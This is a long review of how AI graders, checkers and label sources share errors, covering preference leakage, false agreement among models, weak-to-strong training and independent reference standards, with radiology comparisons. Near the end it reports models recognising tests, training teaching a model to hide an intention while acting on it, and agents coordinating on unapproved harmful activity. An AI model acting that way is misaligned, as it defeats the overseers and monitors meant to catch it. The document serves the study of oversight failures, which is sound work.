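Disagreements are also a natural place to look for errors in a large dataset. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check the labels in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with written reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. GPT-5.4 produced 439,812 labels from 24,434 reports, and 96.4% of them matched the originals.

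The exception was lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, where agreement was only 79.4% and kappa was 0.31. In some of the original labels, any mention of small lymph nodes seems to have counted as disease. Abbreviations and negated phrases caused other conflicts.

Radiologists reviewed 100 disagreements about lymphadenopathy and 100 about the other abnormalities. Excluding the few where both labels fitted the report, they supported GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements about lymphadenopathy and 72 of 97 about the others. This is good evidence that replacing the original label with GPT-5.4's would usually help where the two conflict. It is not evidence about the roughly 424,000 labels on which the two agreed, and Yamagishi and colleagues warn against treating these reviews as estimates of overall accuracy.

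They dealt with this gap by having radiologists label all 18 abnormalities in 100 randomly chosen reports. These 1,800 labels included agreements as well as disagreements. The team used them to compare the original labels, GPT-5.4's labels, and the majority vote of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Source of labels | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CT-RATE labels | 97.6% | 93.8% | 0.923 |
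| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 95.1% | 0.940 |
| Majority of three models | 98.6% | 96.0% | 0.951 |

The language models rank higher, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three measures. GPT-5.4 also had slightly lower sensitivity than the original labels (94.4% compared with 96.3%), and those intervals overlap too.

The accuracy gap between GPT-5.4 and the original labels was 0.8 percentage points in the random sample, smaller than the reviewed disagreements suggest. If every label on which the two agreed were correct, the reviews and the number of disagreements would imply an accuracy of about 99.3% for GPT-5.4 and 97.2% for the original labels, a gap of 2.1 points. The random sample had only 100 reports, so the difference between the two gaps could be chance. The tasks also differed, because the radiologists who reviewed disagreements chose between two proposed labels, while those who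 labelled the random sample worked from the report text.

Both checks used the reports, not the scans, as the reference, so neither can detect an abnormality that the reporting radiologist missed. Yamagishi and colleagues plan to release the majority-vote labels for public use. Anyone who later tests GPT-5.4 on these labels will be using a reference for which GPT-5.4 supplied one of the three votes and a smaller model from the same family supplied another.

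### AI graders and the models they taught

When a task such as writing an essay has no single correct answer, an AI grader's preferences often serve as the reference. Researchers have found that such graders tend to favour their own writing, which they call self-preference or egocentric bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader also favours other models trained on its writing.

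Three source models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were then trained on each set of answers. These copies started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's output. Finally, the source models graded the trained models in pairs on two public sets of questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

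To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compared how often a successor won when its own source model was the grader with how often it won when the rival's source model was. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that successor i wins with grader j:

Average for successor i: A(i, j) = (W(i, i) + W(i, j))/2

Leakage score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i, j))/A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i))/A(j, i)]

If each grader gives its own successor 60% of the wins and the rival 40%, each successor's average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. A score of zero means the choice of grader makes no difference on balance.

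For Mistral successors, the score was 23.6% when the graders were GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% when they were Llama and Gemini. For Qwen successors, the scores with the same pairs of graders were 27.9% and 21.9%. If two successors were equally good and both graders were equally biased toward their own, a score of 23.6% would mean that each grader gave its own successor about 62% of the wins.

By contrast, GPT-4o and Llama had scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. These scores do not show that the two graders were unbiased, because the score depends on graders disagreeing. It would also be near zero if both favoured the same style and gave the same successor an unfair advantage. The main experiments had no human judgements that could show whether this happened.

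Li and colleagues next varied the relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral successors and graders from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Writer of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the grader's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
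| A close relative of the grader | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The results for models trained on the grader's answers matter most for long chains. In one experiment, a Mistral model trained on the grader's answers wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The grader favored this second model almost as strongly as one trained directly on its answers. Replacing the grader with a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4o had written the data, reduced the bias by more than half. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as graders, little of the bias remained.

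When asked to identify their successors, the graders did about as well as guessing or worse. But in 82.4% of cases, a small classifier correctly identified which of the three source models had taught a successor, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The successors had evidently picked up distinctive habits, which could influence a grader even if it could not identify their source.

Style probably caused part of the bias. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove features of style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Bias was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, where grading depends more on taste.

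Mixing in other training data also reduced the bias. The bias rose with the share of answers that came from the grader, whether the rest came from people or a variety of other models. There was no clear threshold below which it disappeared, so a developer can't assume that a small amount of the grader's text is harmless.

Scores also differed greatly between training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on the source model's answers gave the 23.6% score, while direct preference optimisation gave 5.2%. But with direct preference optimisation, the successor first learned from human-written answers, and the source model only chose between pairs of responses. The lower score may therefore have more to do with not copying the source model's text than with the training method itself. Showing a successor four of the source model's answers as examples, without training on them, gave a score of −2.7%.

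If the successor already exists, a developer can try to correct the grader. Li and colleagues tested this on answers that people had also judged. GPT-4 was the grader, and the models it compared included some that had learned from GPT outputs, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly favored these successors more often than it wrongly favored their rivals. Contextual calibration, which adjusts the grader's scores using a separate set of examples, reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Asking the grader to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers slightly increased it, although rewriting had helped in the earlier experiment.

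The effect on public rankings is much less certain. AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 model as its grader, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than did LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. It ranked the grader itself one place higher. Differences this small, across only four models, could have many other causes. The graders in the main experiments date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less biased. Developers who want an unrelated grader may have trouble identifying one, because most companies do not disclose which models' output they trained on.

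## When the checking model shares the blind spots of the model it checks

An AI grader with no connection to the model it grades has no successor to favour, but it can still make the same mistakes. Developers often use AI models to grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply rewards and watch deployed systems, mostly because models are faster and cheaper than people. When one model checks another, someone can look into the answers it rejects, but nobody has a reason to look into a wrong answer it accepts. Agreement between two models is therefore good evidence that an answer is right only if they tend to fail on different cases.

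### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases in which two checkers accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each checker accepts false claims (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is zero when the errors are independent:

False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

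The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. All the rates are shares of false claims, so they leave out true claims that a checker wrongly rejects.

For example, suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the rate of false agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, the rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 2.5%. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the checker accepts only 5% of false claims. The table shows the results for 1,000 false claims, of which the model accepts 100 and the checker accepts 50.

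| Error correlation | Both accept | Model's errors that the checker rejects | Checker's errors that the model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 of 100 | 25 of 50 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 50 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

At a correlation of 0.3, disagreement exposes only about half of the better checker's errors. The check is useful even in the worst case, because the checker still rejects half of the false claims that the model accepts. But it accepts the other half, and those claims then appear to have been confirmed by two models.

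The formula also fits the earlier example of discrepant analysis in which most errors were shared. The model and the old labels each wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people, including 7.5% whom both flagged. The correlation between their errors is 0.72, and re-reading the cases where they disagree exposes only a quarter of the model's false alarms.

### Accuracy, independence and model families

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came from five model families, including Llama and Qwen. Each model judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and questions about a passage of text.

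The team compared two ways of getting a verdict from each model. The first used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The second used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to separate true claims from false ones. Two models can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so the probes' errors might have been more independent across models.

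The models answered "Yes" too readily, so their answers had a false agreement rate of 30.2%. For a fairer comparison, the team raised the threshold until each model's answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. They tried a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which fits a boundary between the two sets of activations.

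| Source of the verdicts | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The average error correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched answers. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from labels, since the probes were trained on labelled claims and the models answered without such training. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

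Developers often choose a checker from another model family, hoping it will make different errors. With mass-mean probes, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two checkers each accept 21% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.30, they both accept the same false claim 9.4% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.23 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.30 but lowering one checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 7.5%. Individual pairs in the experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

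### A check that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement requires labels showing which claims are false, and Gorbett and colleagues point out that these labels are missing where oversight matters most. As a partial substitute, they pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one must be true, so a checker that accepts both has made an error. If two checkers both accept both claims, they share an error, and anyone can count these cases without knowing the right answers. The rate of these cases is called the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

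The rate at which both checkers accept a false claim can be much higher than this floor. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and without labels it looks exactly like agreement on the truth.

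Two X-ray models that rely on chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung could easily make this error. Given an image of a lung that has fully re-expanded but still has a drain beside it, both might wrongly accept the statement that the lung has collapsed and reject the statement that it has not. Each model's answers would then be consistent with each other and match the other model's answers.

In the experiment, the floor captured 71–98% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes", and adjusting for it lowered the range to 30–78%. For probes on the three harder datasets, the floor captured only 5–39%. The probes had trained on both claims of each pair, which taught them to be consistent, so many of their remaining errors produced no contradiction. A low floor can therefore mean either that two checkers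 rarely share errors or that they are consistent when they do.

On the same three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of what two models' adjusted answers both accepted was false, but the provable floor was only 2% to 11%. Comparing a model's answers in two languages also misses errors the answers share. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that in 225 of 11,401 cases where the answers matched (2%), the shared answer was wrong.

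When two probes accept the same claim, their confidence gives some clue to whether it is false. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two mass-mean or logistic probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. In the least confident tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. This ranking helps a reviewer decide which claims to check first, but false claims that both probes accept confidently will still be near the bottom of the list.

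### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked how the similarity of models' mistakes changes as models improve. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the team created CAPA, a measure that corrects for this. It has the same form as kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracy. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, for a total agreement of 65.3%. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

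The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even after the team controlled for shared developers. The team then graded the other models against one model's answers. Models more accurate than this judge scored too low, while less accurate ones scored too high because any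 wrong answer they shared with it counted as correct.

Goel and colleagues found a related bias when models judged written answers without a reference answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. A judge can therefore be biased without the preference leakage described earlier.

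Part of the measured similarity may come from the questions. Both CAPA and the 33% baseline assume that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly. If one tempting option attracts 80% of wrong answers and two others attract 10% each, two independent models that are both wrong will pick the same option 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses this by estimating the baseline from other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

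Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compared how 38 models structured their responses to ordinary prompts by testing how well pairs of responses compressed together. Pairs of models whose responses differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave only about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7).

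Some strong models appear to fail independently on some tasks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. But in a study of AI judges, Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated of 36 pairs, at 0.60. The versions and tasks differed, so a low correlation on one kind of work is weak evidence that it will be low on another.

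### Adding more checkers

That study was Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors:

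Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, which fits what Gorbett and colleagues found about pairing across families.

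Researchers disagree about the cause. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so items that are easy for people but hard for models would not count as difficult.

Faulty reference answers could also make models appear to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on questions asking for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

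Correlations between pairs of models also do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two. If all their errors are independent, all three fail together on 12.5% of questions. But there could instead be four equally common kinds of question: one that only the first model gets wrong, one that only the second gets wrong, one that only the third gets wrong, and one that all three get wrong. The errors of any two models would still be uncorrelated, but all three would fail together on 25% of questions.

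Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have found the right answer to any of those 17. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

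### Weak-to-strong training

Shared mistakes also matter when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor, did better than it, and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them.

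Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. The strong models averaged 75.1% accuracy at first, and the weak supervisors, which had been trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. The strong models reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, and 86.3% when trained on correct labels instead.

The strong models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once the team accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Accuracy therefore explained much of the apparent effect of similarity, and the experiment did not vary similarity separately to test its effect.

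The team also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the strong model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the strong model avoided most of the supervisor's errors, answering 71.9% of these questions correctly, but it still failed on the other 28%.

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear model inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the model trained on them has an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Picking the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. The proof does not cover ordinary training of large networks, but it fits the earlier evidence on masks, in which random errors averaged out and consistent ones did not.

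A successor can represent some errors very well, including reliance on a shortcut such as a chest drain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses such cases mathematically and finds that the successor learns less of the misleading pattern when the two models represent it differently.

Developers can't identify the harmful errors by comparing supervisors on unlabelled data, because disagreements between supervisors don't reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which training on one supervisor's labels helps in the first and does harm in the second, even though each supervisor gives the same answers in both. A small number of correct labels can show which situation applies. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead describes a method that tries to learn which of the weak model's labels to trust. It notes that confidently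 wrong labels do the most damage when the new data differ from the old.

### How far the radiology evidence carries over

The evidence from radiology on shared errors and reference standards applies well to language models, because the arithmetic is the same. Two panels of radiologists can each reach a consensus with a threshold that is too low, and nine AI judges can all give the same wrong answer. A model also scores too high against labels that repeat its mistakes, whether those labels come from a radiologist who accepted the model's draft or from an AI judge with the same misconception.

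The anchoring findings need more caution when applied to AI checkers. The experiments on drafts apply directly to people who review AI output, and text annotators showed the same effect as radiologists, but these experiments do not show that an AI checker anchors on another model's argument. Gorbett and colleagues had their models judge fixed claims separately, and they suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

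How much people's errors overlap may be no guide to how much AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimated that human panels were worth about twice as many independent votes as AI panels. That estimate probably overstates the independence of human panels, because it treats each person's label as a separate random draw. Still, radiologists often disagree about a doubtful image, which lets a developer see that the label is uncertain. Similar models may agree on such an image, and the developer could then miss the uncertainty.

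Radiology also has better ways to check whether a reading was right. A pathologist can examine tissue from a suspicious nodule, a CT scan can show a pneumothorax that an X-ray missed, and a patient's later health can prove a diagnosis wrong. In separate evaluations, the dental AI described earlier scored far lower against three-dimensional scans than against readers of the same X-rays. These checks are incomplete because doctors seldom biopsy people whose scans look normal, and some missed disease stays hidden for years.

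Some judgements about AI can be checked directly. For example, a programmer can run code that a model wrote to see whether it works. But no comparable test can show whether a model recognised a situation as a test, or whether its stated reason for an action was the real one. Later events might settle these questions, but possibly only after the harm that the check should have prevented.

When experiments on a model can answer a question, evidence about AI can be stronger than anything available in radiology. Researchers can run a model again with a hint removed and see whether its answer changes, but a radiologist can't remove a drain and take an otherwise identical X-ray. Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden motive and test whether a checker finds it.

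The comparison is weakest where a model could have a stake in how people label it. A radiologist's label doesn't change the lung, but labels on a model's behaviour can determine how its developer trains it next. The internal readings described earlier suggest that models sometimes recognise tests, and OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning showed that training can teach a model to hide an intention while still acting on it. This can happen even if the model has no wish to protect itself, because the training rewards behaviour that earns good labels.

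Shared blind spots make past error rates a less reliable guide. Two copies of a model might make fairly independent errors on factual claims but still both fail when judging whether one of them has misbehaved. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. A low error correlation on routine questions would be poor evidence that one such agent would report another.

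## Ways to keep the reference independent

When two models make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, so a developer needs some answers that neither model has influenced. Getting these answers takes expert time that could have been spent labeling more training data, and each method of getting them still misses some kinds of error.

### Blind test sets

The most direct safeguard is a test set that experts label before seeing any model's output and that developers never use for training. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025) used one to test a commercial AI service that looks for 16 types of finding on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. The team chose 229 scans from a public collection that had not been used to train the service. Two senior radiologists read every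 scan without seeing the AI's output or anyone else's report, and settled disagreements by consensus or with a third radiologist. The team then scored the AI and four other radiologists against these answers.

The senior radiologists looked at the AI's output afterwards, but only to classify its mistakes by severity. If they had revised their answers at that stage, the AI would have influenced the reference for its own test. The methods section is clear about this order, but according to the flow chart's caption, the two radiologists set the reference from both the scans and the tables of results. Some of the authors work for the service's maker, so a dated record of the blind answers would have been reassuring.

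Across all findings, the AI had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the four radiologists. Results for individual findings varied far more.

| Finding | AUC of the four radiologists | AUC of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low bone density in the spine | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Widened pulmonary artery | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Kidney masses | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.78 |

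The radiologists answered only yes or no, so each AUC is the average of their sensitivity and specificity. The lowest score for bone density, 0.504, is what a reader would get by marking one of the 126 affected patients and nobody else. Carelessness can hardly explain a score that low. The AI applied a fixed numerical cut-off for low density, and the reference evidently used a similar one, while the four radiologists seem not to have treated low density as something to report. Blinding kept the AI's answers out of the reference, but the AI could still benefit from sharing the reference's definitions.

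A blind reference can also be unfair to a good model. If the AI finds a real nodule that both senior radiologists overlooked, the finding is counted as a false alarm. The AI had 262 false alarms, compared with 5 to 27 for each radiologist, and some of the AI's may have been real findings.

Drawing masks blind takes a lot of work, but a blind measurement can be an easier check. In *Performance of an AI-powered visualization software platform for precision surgery*, Weitz, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) tested software that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans. For the reference, an AI tool drafted masks, trained laypeople edited them, and two radiologists accepted or rejected the results. But before seeing any masks, the radiologists measured each tumour on the original scan.

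The software's measurement of a tumour's longest dimension differed from each radiologist's by a median of about 6.4 mm, compared with 3.2 mm between the two radiologists. For tumour size, the blind measurements do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the software performs within the range of variation between radiologists.

A length measurement can't show whether a mask has the right shape or position, and the masks were still AI-assisted. Both radiologists reviewed 90 of them, and the team kept only the 74 that both finally approved. Some of the rejected masks had missed additional tumours or disease in the skin. The software's median Dice score of 0.76 therefore covers only scans where the drafting and editing had succeeded. Tracing the 16 rejected cases by hand would have made the test harder and more informative.

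Even a blind test set becomes less useful with repeated use. Each time a developer keeps whichever version scores best, the selected model is fitted a little more closely to that test set. Ionescu and colleagues avoided this in the skull-base study by choosing their final models with other scans and testing on the reserved scans only at the end.

### Auditing labels that nobody disputes

Re-reading only disputed labels, as in discrepant analysis, misses the errors that the model and the dataset share. Suppose a model agrees with 9,600 of a dataset's 10,000 labels, and 200 of those agreed labels are wrong. A random sample of 300 agreed labels would contain about six of these errors, and the chance that it contains none is 0.2%.

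If the sample does contain no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. For a true error rate p, the chance that n random labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean labels, the error rate is probably below 3/300 = 1%. A set of 100,000 labels could still contain up to 1,000 errors.

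The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only 70% of them can put an upper limit of 3/(0.7 × 300) = 1.4% on the error rate. To catch more errors, auditors should label the sample without seeing the existing labels, because people tend to accept a label they have seen.

The limit also applies only to the overall error rate. If 2% of the patients have an untreated pneumothorax, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six labels are correct, they show only that the error rate in that group is probably below 39%. A developer who suspects that a model relies on chest drains should draw a separate, larger sample of patients without drains.

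### Publishing the unresolved score

An audit often finds mistakes in the reference, and the developer must then decide whether to recalculate the model's score. Correcting only the disputed labels inflates the score, for the reasons given earlier. It is safer to publish the original score and describe the investigation separately.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* shows how much this can matter. Compared with laboratory culture, the panel had an overall sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 99.6% for detecting microbes. When the evaluators investigated the conflicting results, further tests supported the panel in 76 of 79 apparent false alarms, four of which concerned a resistance gene, and supported culture in 14 of the panel's 20 apparent misses. Recalculating with these results would have raised the sensitivity to about 94%.

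The higher figure might be closer to the truth, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. The evaluators did not retest samples in which culture and the panel agreed, so an infection that both missed would remain undetected. Like the panel, most of the further tests used PCR, which detects genetic material, so DNA from dead bacteria or contamination could have caused false positives in both.

Unresolved scores can understate a good model's accuracy, but readers can allow for that if the evaluators report what the investigation found.

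### Evidence from outside the image

Tissue samples and later illness can reveal mistakes that every reader of an image would make. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found that 93 of 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging used such evidence or a definitive scan. Only five of the 186 explained why they had chosen their reference.

Doctors rarely biopsy people who appear healthy, which causes verification bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have cancer, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 160 of them along with 80 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 240 flagged people but only 76 of the 760 it didn't flag. If they choose those 76 at random, they will find four cancers on average. The model will then have flagged 160 of the 164 cancers found by biopsy, so its sensitivity will appear to be about 98% instead of 80%.

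| People with a biopsy | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| All flagged, random tenth of the rest | 97.6% | 47.4% |
| The same people, counting each cleared person ten times | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| All flagged, a suspicious-looking tenth of the rest, counted ten times | 57.1% | 88.9% |

Counting each cleared person ten times corrects the bias if doctors chose those people at random. In the last row, doctors chose people who looked unwell and found 12 cancers instead of four, so the same correction makes the model look much worse than it is. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues identified 48 methods for correcting verification bias. These rely on different assumptions about why some patients went unchecked, which a developer may be unable to test.

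Evaluators can instead follow the cleared patients and record who becomes ill. This creates another bias if follow-up is less accurate than a biopsy. In the same example, the model cleared 40 people with cancer. If two years of follow-up find only 20 of those cancers, the measured sensitivity is 160/180 = 89%.

The reference is easier to keep independent when researchers can create cases whose answers they know. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing detectors of AI-written text, compares human papers published between 1995 and 2020 with text the researchers generated using AI models, so nobody has to judge who wrote each passage. The remaining risk is that constructed cases differ from the text a detector will be used on.

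### Estimating errors without a correct answer

Without outside evidence, statisticians can try to estimate several labellers' error rates from how often they agree. One method, latent class analysis, treats each patient's true condition as unobserved. With three labellers, it has seven unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each labeller. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers because they must add up to 100%. Seven numbers are just enough to solve for the unknowns, leaving none to test the method's assumptions.

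Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 that handles more labellers and more than two possible answers. It starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the probability of every answer, giving more weight to the more reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

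Both methods usually assume that labellers err independently among patients with the same true condition. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and a labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A positive answer multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises the probability from 20% to 67%. A second positive answer, from an equally good, independent labeller, raises it to 94%. If the second labeller copies the first, the probability should stay at 67%, but a method that assumes independence will still calculate 94%.

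Copied answers also distort the estimated error rates. The table shows the error rates that latent class analysis would estimate for a source model, a successor that always gives the same answer as the source, and a blind reader. All three are in fact equally accurate, and the reader's errors are independent of the models'.

| Labeller | True sensitivity and specificity | Estimated sensitivity and specificity |
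|---|---|---|
| Source model | 80%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| Successor | 80%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| Blind reader | 80%, 90% | 56.7%, 86.3% |

Because the two models never disagree, the method treats their shared answer as the truth and counts every disagreement with the reader as the reader's error. The estimates fit the data perfectly. Real successors copy their sources less exactly, so the distortion would usually be smaller but in the same direction.

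Statisticians have developed versions that allow for shared errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite work in which versions with different assumptions about those errors fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A developer therefore can't tell from the labels' agreement which version is right. The developer could count a family of related models as one labeller, or use some blind labels to measure how often the models err together.

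### Keeping every reader's answer

Keeping each reader's mask separate makes a model's score easier to interpret. Suppose three readers outline the same pneumothorax. One mask covers 100 pixels, another covers 80 of those, and the smallest covers 40 of the 80. The majority mask then has 80 pixels. A model that reproduces the smallest mask has a Dice score of 80/120 = 0.67 against the majority, which looks mediocre. Against the separate readers, it scores 0.57, 0.67 and 1.00, so it has evidently learned one reader's convention.

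The CT study by Nechaev and colleagues shows that a merged label can hide a large conflict. The AI's AUC of 0.90 for low bone density means its sensitivity was at least 80%, so it found at least 100 of the 126 affected patients. If the reference had been the four radiologists' majority vote, nearly all of those detections would have counted as false alarms. The team could see this conflict because it had kept each radiologist's answers in a separate table.

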